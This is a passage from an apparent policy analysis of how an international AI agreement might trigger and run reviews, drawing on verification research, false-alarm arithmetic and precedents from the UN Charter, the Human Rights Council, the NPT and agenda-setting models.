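Mowshowitz considers perplexity highly useful despite its faults, and quotes two METR staff members who welcomed the publication. One thought perplexity was a much better guide than computing power because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

The proposal was for a limit, which is more demanding than a review trigger. A company that reaches a limit has to stop, whereas one that sets off a trigger only causes governments to meet, so it has less reason to distort the figure. But if distortion takes almost no effort, a weak reason may be enough. The first objection also applies fully to a trigger. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A trigger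 based on perplexity would probably have missed the introduction of reasoning models, a major development.

凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Adding these measures would make gaming harder but would also give the parties more measurements to dispute.

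### Breakthroughs outside the agreement and failures of verification

A breakthrough outside the agreement is the hardest of the five events to define. Finke describes one fairly concrete version, in which a non-member state that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the agreement allows. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre is 12 months, but the fastest any developer has finished a frontier data centre is about four months. Finke therefore recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, so that the agreement's members could stay ahead. If the parties noticed construction at the start, they would also have at least four months to meet.

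A new algorithm needs no new building, so it might arrive without the warning that construction gives. Intelligence agencies would probably hear of it first, and a government may not want to show its evidence to rivals. The other parties would then have to trust the government's claim or ignore it.

Some verification failures are much clearer than others. A refused inspection or a missed reporting deadline has a date and usually a document, but if inspectors find something odd, the parties have to decide how odd it must be to justify a meeting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chips have been used. Inspectors would examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at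 least one. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 10% if it contained 100. Aarne and Petrie would add other layers of checking, and they also expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations.

Audits of how companies use their computing power also have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload so that auditors can verify a slowdown. They think the basic method is not robust enough, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. In their illustration, research to make AI more capable takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. An audit with a 6% error should therefore detect a company that ignores the agreement entirely, but it could not reliably detect one that exceeds its allowance by a few per cent. If the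 trigger were set that low, honest companies would often set it off.

### How many alarms would be real?

Any test for an uncertain event produces some false alarms, which can outnumber real events when those events are rare. Suppose a material change occurs in 10% of quarters, and the test catches 80% of those changes but also fires in 15% of the quarters without one.

Over 1,000 quarters there would be 100 changes, and the test would catch 80 of them. It would also give 135 false alarms in the other 900 quarters, so 80 of the 215 alarms, or about 37%, would be real. This share is low because quarters without a change are nine times as common as quarters with one.

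The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows with two tests assume that they make their errors independently.

| Case | Changes caught | Alarms that are real | Alarms in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 80% | 37% | 4.3 |
| False positives cut to 5% | 80% | 64% | 2.5 |
| Changes in 30% of quarters | 80% | 70% | 6.9 |
| Either of two such tests is enough | 96% | 28% | 6.9 |
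| Both tests must fire | 64% | 76% | 1.7 |

Adding measures, as Kaplan suggests, can therefore help or hurt. If any one measure can trigger a review, the parties will miss fewer changes but hold more unnecessary meetings. When a review requires a signal from several measures, most alarms will be real, but more changes will go unnoticed. Assuming that the measures are independent is also optimistic, since several would probably come from the same company's data and share its errors.

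The problem is milder when the technology changes rapidly, as the third row shows. If something material happens in nearly a third of quarters, even a mediocre test is right more often than not. But the parties would then meet about seven times in five years, and might do better to schedule regular meetings.

A trigger that is usually wrong can still be worth having. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, B the benefit of meeting about a real change now instead of at the next scheduled review, and C the cost of the meeting. Convening is worthwhile when

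pB > C

With p at 37%, the benefit must be at least 2.7 times the cost. Without an alarm, p would be 10% and the benefit would have to be at least ten times the cost. The alarm is useful because it lowers this requirement, even though it is wrong nearly two times in three.

B depends on whether the parties can reach agreement when they meet. If they agree only 4 times in 11, the rate at which the NPT parties have produced consensus documents, the harm they could avoid by agreeing must be about 7.4 times the cost of the meeting to justify calling it. B also shrinks as the next scheduled review approaches, so an alarm that justifies a meeting three years before the review may not justify one three months before it.

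Besides travel and staff, C should include the risk that governments, after several pointless meetings, will send junior officials or stop taking the alarms seriously. This risk is hard to estimate and would probably grow with each false alarm. A first response with a lower C, such as a short meeting of technical officials, would justify acting on weaker evidence.

### How many parties should it take?

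A request threshold works as a second test of whether an event qualifies, because governments judge for themselves whether to ask for a meeting. A higher threshold filters out more false alarms, but it also means that more real events go without a meeting.

If a request needs the support of k of N parties, any N − k + 1 of them can block it by withholding support. The table shows the numbers for twelve parties.

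| Who may call | Supporters needed | Smallest bloc that can deny the request |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 1 | 12 |
| One third | 4 | 9 |
| A majority | 7 | 6 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 5 |

If calling a meeting requires support from one-third of the twelve parties, nine must withhold support to block it. If it requires a majority, six are enough. They need not object publicly, because not answering has the same effect as refusing. Indifferent governments therefore count against the meeting, and their effect matters more as the threshold rises.

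If any single party can call a meeting, nobody can prevent it, and only embarrassment discourages frivolous requests. Russia was able to call the 2007 CFE conference without any supporters, but got nothing from it. A one-third rule requires some coalition but still lets a minority call a meeting. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention reached that threshold in 2018 within a week of the formal request. A majority rule makes it likely that the meeting will have support, but governments content with the present rules can usually block discussion.

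The remaining option is an expert body, whose members could be specialists with access to confidential data and would not need to wait for instructions from member governments. Finke considers a council of experts with the stronger power to approve relaxation, and expects governments to resist it. Governments may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty. Finke suggests asking the council narrower questions instead.

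This objection is much weaker if the experts can only call a meeting, because governments still decide what to do there. But it matters who appoints the experts. If each of the twelve parties names one and the experts follow their governments' instructions, a majority vote among them requires the support of a majority of governments. Fixed terms, a low voting threshold and a duty on developers to give the body their data would all help.

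### When two states host most of the development

Equal votes can be misleading when two of the parties, realistically the United States and China, host most frontier AI development. Suppose each has four reliable allies among the twelve parties, and the other two are unaligned.

- Under a one-third rule, either bloc of five can call a meeting alone, and neither can stop the other from doing so.
- Under a majority rule, each bloc needs both unaligned parties to call a meeting. To deny one, it needs only one of them.
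- If the two hosts both prefer no meeting, their combined ten votes deny a request under either rule. The two unaligned parties could then get a meeting only if one party were enough.

The last case seems quite plausible. Both hosts might want to protect their companies' secrets, or to avoid new restrictions while each tries to get ahead. States without frontier developers would bear some of the risk but have little say over whether anyone discusses that risk.

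They would also know less, because most of the early evidence in the first table appears inside companies in two countries. Ten other governments could have enough votes to request a meeting but no evidence to support the request until an incident became public. For these states, access to information may be worth more than a lower threshold. An expert body that can inspect developers and call a meeting on its own authority would give them both information and an easier way to get a meeting.

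No threshold gives the other ten power over the outcome. If the meeting works by consensus, either host can block a decision, and even a decision by vote would achieve little if the host most affected refused to carry it out. A low threshold can still make a host explain itself to the others, though this is a much smaller gain.

### Reviews that never took place

Article 109 of the UN Charter shows how a right to call a review can go unused. It allows a general conference to review the Charter if two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council vote for one, so no permanent member can veto the call. The article also provided an easier route after ten years, when the question would go on the Assembly's agenda and a simple majority there, with seven votes in the Council as it then was, would be enough.

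Governments met that lower threshold in 1955. The Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to consider when that might be, and the Council concurred. The conference has never been held. The decision set no date, and governments had little incentive to choose one, because any change to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council.

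The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, which bans hostile manipulation of natural processes such as the weather, required a first review conference, held in 1984. A majority of the parties may request further conferences at intervals of at least five years. If ten years pass without one, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, must ask all the parties whether they want a conference, and must convene it if one third of them or ten, whichever is fewer, say yes. The parties held another review in 1992.

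The Secretary-General, as depositary, consulted the parties in 2013. There were nearly 80 parties, and ten affirmative answers would have been enough to convene a conference. No conference followed, so presumably fewer than ten parties said yes. That is a very low collective threshold, about one party in eight, and the parties only had to reply. Meanwhile, scientists had begun to discuss deliberate cooling of the climate far more seriously than in 1992. A review could have examined this kind of technical change, even though the research is not a hostile use.

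Different remedies might have worked in each case. Article 109 could have required the vote to include a date. A still lower threshold might not have helped the environmental convention, since so few governments were interested. The convention could instead have made a conference automatic unless a majority of the parties objected.

### A trigger that needs no request

The General Assembly has adopted a rule that triggers a meeting without anyone having to request it. The rule comes from a resolution on the use of the veto in the Security Council, adopted without a vote in April 2022. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must convene a debate on the situation within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already meeting on it in an emergency special session.

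The rule was used almost immediately. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea on 26 May 2022, and the Assembly held its first debate on 8 June, within the deadline. It has since debated other vetoes, including ones on aid to Syria and the war in Gaza. None of these debates required a government to collect signatures or a majority to agree that the veto was important enough.

The resolution has had a modest effect on behaviour. Russia and the United States have each cast several vetoes since it was adopted. It does not require the Assembly to decide anything, and the Assembly cannot overturn a veto. The rule does reliably produce a public occasion at which the state that cast the veto can explain it and others can answer. This may make some governments hesitate before casting a veto, but there is no record of the vetoes they decide against.

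The rule works smoothly because a veto is a public act with a date, and the Council records who cast it. Few events in AI are as easy to identify. The exceptions include a refused inspection, a missed report, and a developer's formal notice that a model had passed an agreed test score. An agreement could make any of these trigger a meeting automatically, without anyone having to judge how serious it was. After a breakthrough or a suspicious audit, a government or expert body would still need to call the meeting. Developers might avoid giving notice if they knew that a meeting would follow, so a duty to notify would need its own checks.

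## Which design is more open to political misuse?

A government may request an event-triggered review mainly to embarrass a rival, just as it may use a scheduled review to protect a friend. An automatic trigger, such as a veto that always leads to a debate, means no government has to decide whom to accuse, but most triggers leave that decision to someone. Governments also call a review political when they dislike the result, so the complaint alone is poor evidence. Outsiders can check more directly whether reviews single out some states and pass over others with similar records, whether criticism follows alliances, and whether unrelated disputes stop the parties from reaching a result.

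The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, is the best place to compare the two designs because it uses both. The General Assembly created it in 2006 to replace a Commission on Human Rights that had lost its credibility. Freedman (2011), in *New Mechanisms of the UN Human Rights Council*, notes that a quarter of the Commission's country resolutions over 60 years concerned Israel and none concerned China. The Council was supposed to do better through two new procedures, one scheduled and one event-triggered.

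### Two procedures in one council

The scheduled procedure, the Universal Periodic Review, covers all 193 UN members in turn. *Country-Specific Scrutiny at the United Nations Human Rights Council* (Piccone and McMillen, 2016) describes three sessions a year with 14 states in each, so a full cycle takes about four and a half years. A government reports on its own record, and any other UN member can then comment and make recommendations. The government under review either accepts each recommendation or "notes" it, neither accepting nor rejecting it outright. No state can veto another's recommendation.

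The triggered procedure is the special session, which a Council member can request with the support of a third of the membership (16 states). The session should open two to five working days after the request. Members are supposed to seek consensus, but they can vote.

The Human Rights Council's special session on Iran in January 2026 shows how quickly event-triggered review can work. Protests began on 28 December, and the authorities themselves reported more than 3,000 deaths, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 39th Special Session of the Human Rights Council*. Iceland and four other governments requested the session on 19 January, and the Council met on 23 January, 26 days after the first protest. That day it voted 25 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to extend an existing fact-finding mission for two years and have it urgently investigate the crackdown, according to UN Geneva's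 *Human Rights Council Adopts Resolution* (2026). Members do not always keep to the time limit, however. An earlier session on Iran, in 2022, opened 13 days after the request, according to the Universal Rights Group.

### Who has faced a special session

The Council's first two special sessions, in July and August 2006, were both about Israel. Twenty-one members called the first, on the occupied Palestinian territories. Sixteen, the minimum required, called the second, on Lebanon, and 12 of them belonged to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an alliance of 57 mainly Muslim states. Canada objected that the first session was one-sided, and France said that governments should not convene such sessions for purely political motives. Switzerland thought the Council would lose credibility if it did not respond. Both resolutions passed, by 29 votes to 11 and by 27 to 11.

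Freedman argues that a one-third threshold favours large blocs, because they can reach it with little outside help. The distribution of seats matters too. The Conversation's *How rights violators keep the UN Human Rights Council focused on Israel* explains that the African and Asian groups have 13 seats each, the Western group has seven, and the OIC has members in four of the five regional groups. For the January 2026 session on Iran, the sponsors had the support of all seven Western and all six Eastern European members. They needed three more to reach 16, and found eight in other regions.

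The attention to Israel has changed a good deal over time.

| Special sessions | Period | On Israel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 12th | 2006–2009 | 6 | 50% |
| 13th to 30th | 2010–May 2021 | 3 | 17% |
| 31st to 40th | August 2021–December 2026 | 0 | 0% |

The threshold stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change. The change probably happened partly because the bloc became less united. Freedman and Houghton (2017) found that after the Arab Spring split the OIC, delegates raised Israel less often and spent more time on Arab states. A one-third trigger seems most open to misuse when a single bloc agrees on a target and can reach the threshold almost alone.

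The table also makes the change look larger than it was. The Council has not held a special session on Israel since May 2021, even during the war in Gaza, but critics of Israel have little need for one. The situation in Palestine and other occupied Arab territories is the only country situation with its own permanent item on the Council's agenda, and Piccone and McMillen count an average of five resolutions a year under it. This regular, scheduled discussion singles out one state more consistently than any trigger could. A fixed cycle therefore protects against such targeting only if it covers every state equally.

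By February 2026, the most frequent subjects were Israel with nine sessions, Syria with five, Sudan with four, Myanmar with three and Iran with two, according to UN Watch's *UNHRC Issue Brief* (2026). Russia had been the subject of one. UN Watch campaigns against what it regards as the Council's bias against Israel, but its count is consistent with Freedman's for the early years.

Different groups of states have requested sessions. UN Watch's *UN rights council calls 9th urgent session on Israel* reports that Arab states initiated the sessions on Israel. Britain requested the 2021 session on Myanmar (Universal Rights Group) and signed the request for the 2023 session on Sudan. The next session, the Council's fortieth, is due to open on 7 December 2026, again on Myanmar. Pakistan requested it for the OIC with European Union backing, and 25 of the 47 members had signed by the time Anadolu Agency's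 *UN Human Rights Council to hold special session on Rohingya* appeared. This request also followed a clear qualifying event. Two weeks earlier, the International Court of Justice had found that Myanmar violated the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya, so the sponsors did not have to make the accusation themselves.

Other serious situations have had no special session. The Council has never held one on China, and UN Watch lists China, Cuba, Pakistan and Qatar among the states that escape critical resolutions altogether. In October 2026, after large-scale fighting resumed in Ethiopia, a group of organisations asked for a session in a letter reproduced in Physicians for Human Rights' *PHR Joins Civil Society Call for a Special Session on Ethiopia* (2026). Two months later the Council had not called one, although it had met on Ethiopia in 2021, during an earlier phase of the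 conflict. CIVICUS's *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026) concludes that the Council's autumn session ignored several current crises and that many members abstained on key votes.

These counts do not prove bias by themselves, since some countries have more or worse abuses than others. Freedman cites one scholar who doubts that the attention to Israel is excessive given the situation of the Palestinians. Comparing the two procedures avoids part of this problem because the country and its record are the same in both. Israel/Palestine dominated the Council's other ways of examining individual countries, but ranked only sixth in the number of periodic-review recommendations received from 2008 to 2014. The top five were Cuba, Iran, Egypt, North Korea and Vietnam, all repressive states. Scheduled reviews with equal coverage spread criticism more widely and seem to match it more closely to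 states' records.

### How allies and rivals criticise each other

Equal coverage still leaves each government free to decide what to say about the state under review. Terman and Byun (2022) studied these choices in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, using recommendations from periodic reviews. These data suit the question well because every state is reviewed in turn, so governments have to decide what to say about their friends as well as their rivals. A special session, by contrast, usually produces statements about a state that a large coalition already opposes.

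Terman and Byun compared patterns across human rights issues and found that politicization varied markedly between them, contrary to the usual view that states condemn their adversaries and go easy on their friends whatever the violation. They explain the variation by how sensitive each issue is for the government under review. States tend to raise sensitive issues, which threaten that government's power and legitimacy, with their adversaries, and safer issues with their friends.

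Counting recommendations could miss political bias. Suppose a rival and an ally each make ten recommendations to the same government. The rival makes eight about political prisoners and rigged elections and two about schools, and the ally does the reverse. They appear equally critical by count, but only the rival has said much that the government would find hard to hear.

*Who gets picked on and why?* (Jang and Woo, 2025) found a similar bias in about 120 recommendations that North Korea made to other states. The study rated each recommendation on a five-point scale based on its main verb. Recommendations to share information or continue existing work counted as praise, and anything from "consider" to "abolish" counted as shaming. States that voted differently from North Korea in the General Assembly, or had imposed sanctions on it, received more shaming and less praise. North Korea also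 shamed other states more over time.

North Korea is an extreme case, and the scale is rough because a polite request to ratify a treaty scores as high as a demand to abolish the death penalty. But the result points in the same direction as Terman and Byun's, and it shows that a state with one of the world's worst records can use an equal speaking turn for its own purposes.

Other researchers put more weight on how governments treat their people. Bae and Cox, whose work Jang and Woo include in their survey of the literature, each find that human rights conditions and political ties help explain which governments receive criticism. McMahon and others stress the divide between democracies and other states. These findings are compatible with Terman and Byun's, because a government with a bad record may well attract more criticism overall while its friends and rivals criticise different things.

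Allied states can also weaken a review. Freedman found that in the first rounds, allies used up speaking time with compliments, and positive comments on Brazil outnumbered critical ones by about ten to one. During Cuba's review, friendly states kept returning to the US embargo, which left less time for Cuba's own record. Iran even encouraged China to tighten its internet censorship.

China has since become better at managing its reviews. Lu (2024), in *Be My Friendly Reviewers*, describes lobbying before a key review and finds that China receives mild criticism and gentle suggestions. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's UPR* reports that China persuaded many states to praise it in 2024, but the number of states that submitted questions in advance had risen from nine in 2009 to 36. This is still considerable scrutiny for a country that the old Commission never criticised in a resolution and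 that has never faced a special session. Equal coverage shifted the politics from which states are reviewed to how reviewers word their comments, and it brought in powerful states that no coalition of 16 would have put on the agenda.

Some governments have also tried to use the scheduled procedure to avoid other scrutiny. After the first periodic reviews, North Korea, China and the Philippines were among those arguing that the Council no longer needed investigators or resolutions for particular countries. If that argument had succeeded, the countries with the most serious cases would have been discussed every four and a half years, for the same number of hours as every other country.

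### Does calling a meeting amount to an accusation?

One argument for a fixed date is that being reviewed doesn't imply wrongdoing. A government can tell its public that its turn has come. This probably helps explain why participation in the UN's Universal Periodic Review was so high for so long. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), all 193 UN members had taken part at least three times before the United States decided in August 2025 not to submit a report for its own review, becoming the first state not to submit one.

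A fixed schedule protects governments from being singled out, but this protection has limits. If a government refuses its turn, the others have to decide whether to pursue it, and that decision singles it out. Lane (2026) distinguishes non-cooperation with the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review from withdrawal and concludes that the review's universal coverage has broken down on several occasions. In the autumn of 2026 the Council adopted a decision on Nicaragua's non-cooperation. In *HRC63* (2026), ISHR urges states to act because the current cycle ends in 2027.

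Calling a special session is more openly hostile than holding a scheduled review. Iran's ambassador described the January session as a "pressure tool", and China opposed holding it because it considered the protests an internal matter. In 2006 Israel said the Council had taken only two weeks to return to the old Commission's culture. A state that feels accused before the meeting opens has less reason to cooperate with what follows.

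But a request for review can be hostile without being misuse. A government that has killed thousands of protesters should expect an accusation, and its next scheduled review could be four years away. Cases are harder to judge when the facts are unclear or several states have done similar things. Evidence from a body outside the dispute can help in those cases, as the court's ruling did for the request on Myanmar.

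A triggered meeting also benefits from a narrow subject. The January session dealt with one crackdown and produced an instruction to one investigation team. A narrow agenda reduces digressions but does not prevent them. Iraq used the session to warn against double standards, and Iran spent part of its time on sanctions and its critics' records. A narrow agenda also does not guarantee a critical result. UN Watch notes that the sessions on Myanmar included praise for its government and that some resolutions on Syria contained language drafted by Syria's supporters.

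### Who can hold the outcome hostage?

The main argument against a fixed date is that every party knows when the others will want an agreement, and can plan to withhold its consent until it gets something unrelated. The blocked nuclear conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 make this a serious worry. The Human Rights Council's periodic review is just as predictable but has no comparable problem, because governments do not need to agree on a single text. At worst, an unhappy state can decline the recommendations other states make to it or waste some of the meeting time.

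This suggests that hostage-taking depends mainly on the consensus rule. The special session would have been just as vulnerable if states friendly to Iran could have blocked the resolution, but the matter was settled by a vote, as it was at the chemical weapons session of 2018. But without consensus, periodic reviews produce separate pieces of advice and no common decision, and a special session can produce a decision that the state concerned rejects.

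Where decisions require consensus, a blocking state can demand more when reviews are further apart. If a decision would be worth V a year to the other parties and they cannot try again for T years, they lose about VT when it is blocked. On this simple view, a state has five times as much leverage at a five-yearly conference as at an annual one. More frequent meetings would weaken each threat but give the state more chances to make one. A right to reconvene on request would also reduce the state's leverage, unless it was prepared to block every meeting.

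Short notice probably makes it harder for a state to block a meeting with opportunistic demands, as supporters of event triggers might argue, because it has only days or weeks to plan. It helps much less against the state that the meeting is about, which already has a motive to block.

### From human rights to AI

The evidence from human rights applies best to reviews of whether a party is keeping its commitments. It applies less well to reviews of whether a threshold or definition still fits the technology, which can be done without accusing anyone. But the two kinds of review are hard to separate when a couple of countries host most frontier development, because a meeting about a new capability would usually also be about one company and the government responsible for it.

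With few parties, no large bloc could dominate the calls for meetings as the OIC did in 2006, but a small group of allies could do so more easily. The parties would also review each other repeatedly, so a government that asked a rival awkward questions one year could expect the same in return. That might make reviews either more careful or more vindictive. Terman and Byun's pattern could easily reappear, with allies asking about incident forms and rivals asking about secret military models.

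In principle, a small membership should reduce the risk that a party blocks meetings over unrelated disputes. Suppose each party independently has a 0.5% chance of blocking any given meeting for this reason. The chance that nobody blocks is about 39% with 190 parties and 94% with twelve. But if each of the two leading AI powers has a 30% chance of blocking and the other ten stay at 0.5%, the chance that nobody blocks falls to 47%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a small membership offers little protection if the most important parties have many unrelated disputes.

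Secrecy is probably the largest difference between the human rights and AI cases. Human rights abuses have victims and witnesses. Despite Iran's internet shutdown, the UN's special rapporteur on the country still received "countless" videos of force against unarmed protesters. An undisclosed model inside a data centre may have no outside witnesses, so the other parties would find it harder to tell whether a request for a meeting was sincere or hostile.

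To show that it had not trained a forbidden model, an innocent party might have to reveal how it uses its chips or how capable its permitted models are. A rival could therefore request a meeting partly to get this information, and would benefit even if the party refused, because the refusal would look suspicious. Scheduled reviews also give rivals a chance to seek such information, but every party must answer questions in turn, and the parties can agree in advance on what each must show.

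That protection depends on the leading states taking their turns. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) still treats universality and equal treatment as core principles for the cycle that follows 2027. The human rights review can continue without the United States because nearly all other countries remain. If the United States or China declined its turn under an AI agreement, the other parties could also keep to the schedule, but they would lose access to much of the technology they had agreed to review.

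## Who decides what a review discusses?

Even when every party attends a review, some have far more say than others over what it covers. Agenda control includes choosing the subjects and choosing which proposals to put to the parties. Most subjects at a scheduled review come from the treaty and earlier conferences. The governments that request a special meeting choose its subject, and have often written a proposal before it opens.

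### Inherited agendas and trades

NPT conferences divide their work among three main committees: one on disarmament, one on safeguards and nuclear-free zones, and one on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. This structure helps weaker states. A government with no nuclear industry and few allies can raise technical aid or disarmament without first recruiting supporters, because both subjects already have a committee.

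New subjects are harder to include because their supporters have to raise them at preparatory meetings and then compete for space in the final text. The chair has considerable power over that text. When the president of the 2026 conference shortened the draft, the references to human control over nuclear weapons disappeared. But a chair usually wants a text everyone can accept, while the sponsors of a special meeting want a particular decision.

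A broad agenda also allows issue linkage, in which parties give way on one subject in return for a concession on another. Suppose one rule benefits country A by 5 and harms country B by 2, and a second rule benefits B by 5 and harms A by 2. If the countries consider the rules separately and each has a veto, B blocks the first and A blocks the second. If they adopt both rules as a package, each country is better off by 3. The NPT parties made a trade of this kind in 1995, which they could hardly have done at a meeting on a single subject. The states without nuclear weapons accepted an indefinite extension of the treaty in return for commitments on disarmament and the Middle East.

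Linkage can also prevent agreement. If the parties must adopt a package whole, each added subject gives someone another reason to block it. If each of ten subjects has an independent 10% chance of raising an unresolvable objection, the package has only a 35% chance of being adopted, compared with 90% for a meeting on any one of them. Regional disputes at recent nuclear reviews blocked text on many unrelated subjects in this way.

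### Police patrols and fire alarms

A request for a special meeting is a kind of complaint, and political scientists have studied what happens when an institution relies on complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to monitor government agencies. In "police patrols", committees look for problems themselves through hearings, audits and inspections. With "fire alarms", they wait for citizens or interest groups to complain. Their argument, as Bawn (1994) explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, was that Congress could control agencies without appearing to monitor them much. Congress may do more monitoring than this suggests, since Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that it oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

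*Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC* (Raustiala, 2004) applied the distinction to treaties. The NAAEC is an environmental agreement that the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated alongside their free-trade deal. It lets any resident or private organisation in the three countries complain that one of the governments is failing to enforce its environmental laws. A secretariat can ask the government for a response and recommend a detailed "factual record" of the case. The three environment ministers vote on whether to prepare the record, and again on whether to publish it.

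Fire alarms are cheaper for governments because the complainants do the searching. People who fish on a river notice pollution as they fish, whereas inspectors would have to travel to many rivers and would find nothing wrong at most of them. The complainants also pay to prepare the case. Governments pay for the office that receives complaints and for responding to them.

These savings depend on the kind of information involved. Raustiala expects fire alarms to work well when many people have some of the evidence and the evidence stays where it is. Real fire departments generally do not patrol, whereas police do because criminals can leave and hide what they have done. On this reasoning, fire alarms would be a poor way to detect a government's secret chemical weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspectors.

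Fire alarms also favour people who can complain. Raustiala warns that groups with narrow interests can monopolise them and so skew what the reviewing body works on. By February 2004, the North American procedure had received 47 complaints in about ten years. Relative to population, complaints against Canada were more than 1,400% higher than those against the United States, and complaints against Mexico were more than 700% higher. Raustiala thinks this is probably because people with a grievance against the United States had stronger remedies in American courts. If so, the figures are a poor guide to which country enforced its laws worst.

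Bawn points out that organised groups already have the expertise to understand what an agency is proposing, while unorganised people must spend time and money to find out. Hall and Miler (2008) note that lobbyists also help sympathetic legislators act on a complaint, which again favours groups with resources.

Complainants may exaggerate because they have a stake in the outcome. Bawn discusses a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins in which a complaint is more believable if it took effort to make, if the complainant would suffer for lying, or if the complainant is known to want the same thing as the listener. A request threshold adds to the effort of complaining. When the sponsors of the 2018 chemical weapons session gathered more than 64 supporters, they gave the others some evidence that the request was serious. But the effort required could also deter a small foreign ministry with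 a good case.

The fire alarm model fits special meetings better than the police patrol model fits scheduled reviews. In many scheduled reviews, governments report on themselves, and Raustiala treats self-reporting as separate from both models. A conference held every five years without inspectors or independent experts may produce little information that the governments do not want to share.

### What a proposer can obtain

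Bawn expects the groups that raise alarms to have more extreme preferences than the legislators who decide. The model in Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) gives an idea of how much such a group can get if it also writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal had local school budgets in mind. A school official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal, and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, which may be far too low.

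Suppose a treaty's possible rules lie on a line, with higher numbers meaning stricter rules. The present rules are at 0, the voter whose support decides the result prefers 4, and the proposer prefers 10. The voter cares only about how far the outcome is from 4. Since the present rules are 4 units away, the voter will accept anything from 0 to 8. The proposer therefore asks for 8 and gets it, assuming the voter says yes when indifferent. If anyone could offer amendments freely, competition between proposals would tend to bring the result to 4.

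Now suppose a crisis makes the present rules worth less, so that keeping them amounts to −2. That is 6 units from the voter's preferred outcome of 4, so the voter will accept anything up to 10. The proposer wants 10 and gets it. The voter is no better off than if the parties had left the crisis unanswered, so the whole benefit goes to the proposer. As Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

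More generally, if the deciding voter prefers m and the status quo is a lower number q, the proposer can get 2m − q, up to its own ideal of 10. If the status quo is already 4 or higher, the voter will not accept anything stricter.

A proposer who can choose when to call the meeting therefore has a reason to wait until things get worse. At 0 it can obtain 8, and at −2 it can obtain 10. A fixed cycle removes this choice of date, although a crisis may still come just before a scheduled review. Things can also get worse without a crisis. If AI systems improve while a treaty's text stays the same, the rules may protect the parties less each year.

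Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes a single vote in which the proposer knows everyone's preferences and nobody trades votes or forms coalitions. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The sponsors of the 2018 chemical weapons decision, for instance, had to defeat five amendments, so they did not have the complete control that the model assumes.

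Repeated votes could make a proposer even stronger. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a proposer who makes a series of offers, each designed around what has already passed. The proposer gets its favourite outcome wherever the process starts, even if the voters look ahead. The result requires a wide range of possible policies, as when legislators divide up benefits. For a treaty whose parties vote often, this would be a reason not to let one government or official write all the drafts.

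### When every party can block

Under consensus, the deciding voter is the party that least wants a change. The next table applies the same formula to different decision rules. The proposer is still at 10, and the crisis is assumed to change how well the present rules work but not what any party prefers.

| Rule and position of the deciding party | Outcome from 0 | Outcome after a crisis moves the status quo to −2 |
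|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, deciding voter at 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Two-thirds vote, deciding voter at 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus, most reluctant party at 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Consensus, most reluctant party at −2 | 0 (no change) | −2 (no change) |

A two-thirds rule limits the proposer somewhat more than a majority rule does, because the proposer must win over voters who are more reluctant. A consensus rule limits the proposer much more. If the most reluctant party wants rules slightly stricter than the present ones, the proposer can get a small change, and a crisis makes a larger one possible. If that party prefers weaker rules, the proposer gets no change, however bad the crisis is for everyone else.

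In the last row, the crisis has changed the rules to exactly what the reluctant party wants. A state that caused the event could well be in this position. Syria, for example, would have had no reason to accept new powers to investigate chemical attacks if the 2018 session had needed its consent.

Writing the first draft is therefore much less of an advantage under consensus. The proposer can still choose among the texts that everyone would accept, but it cannot threaten inaction against a party that prefers it. Making a series of proposals would not help either, since that party could reject each one that left it worse off. Issue linkage might help if the others could offer that party something it wanted on another subject, but a narrow special meeting may leave them nothing to offer.

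### How disasters attract attention

In the proposal model, a crisis matters because it makes the present situation worse. Disasters also make the public and policymakers pay more attention to problems they had been ignoring. Birkland calls sudden disasters that have this effect "focusing events". *After Disaster*, Birkland's 1997 study of American policy, compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

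The results varied by type of disaster. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. According to Birkland, public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were harder to see, and opinion on nuclear power was already highly polarised.

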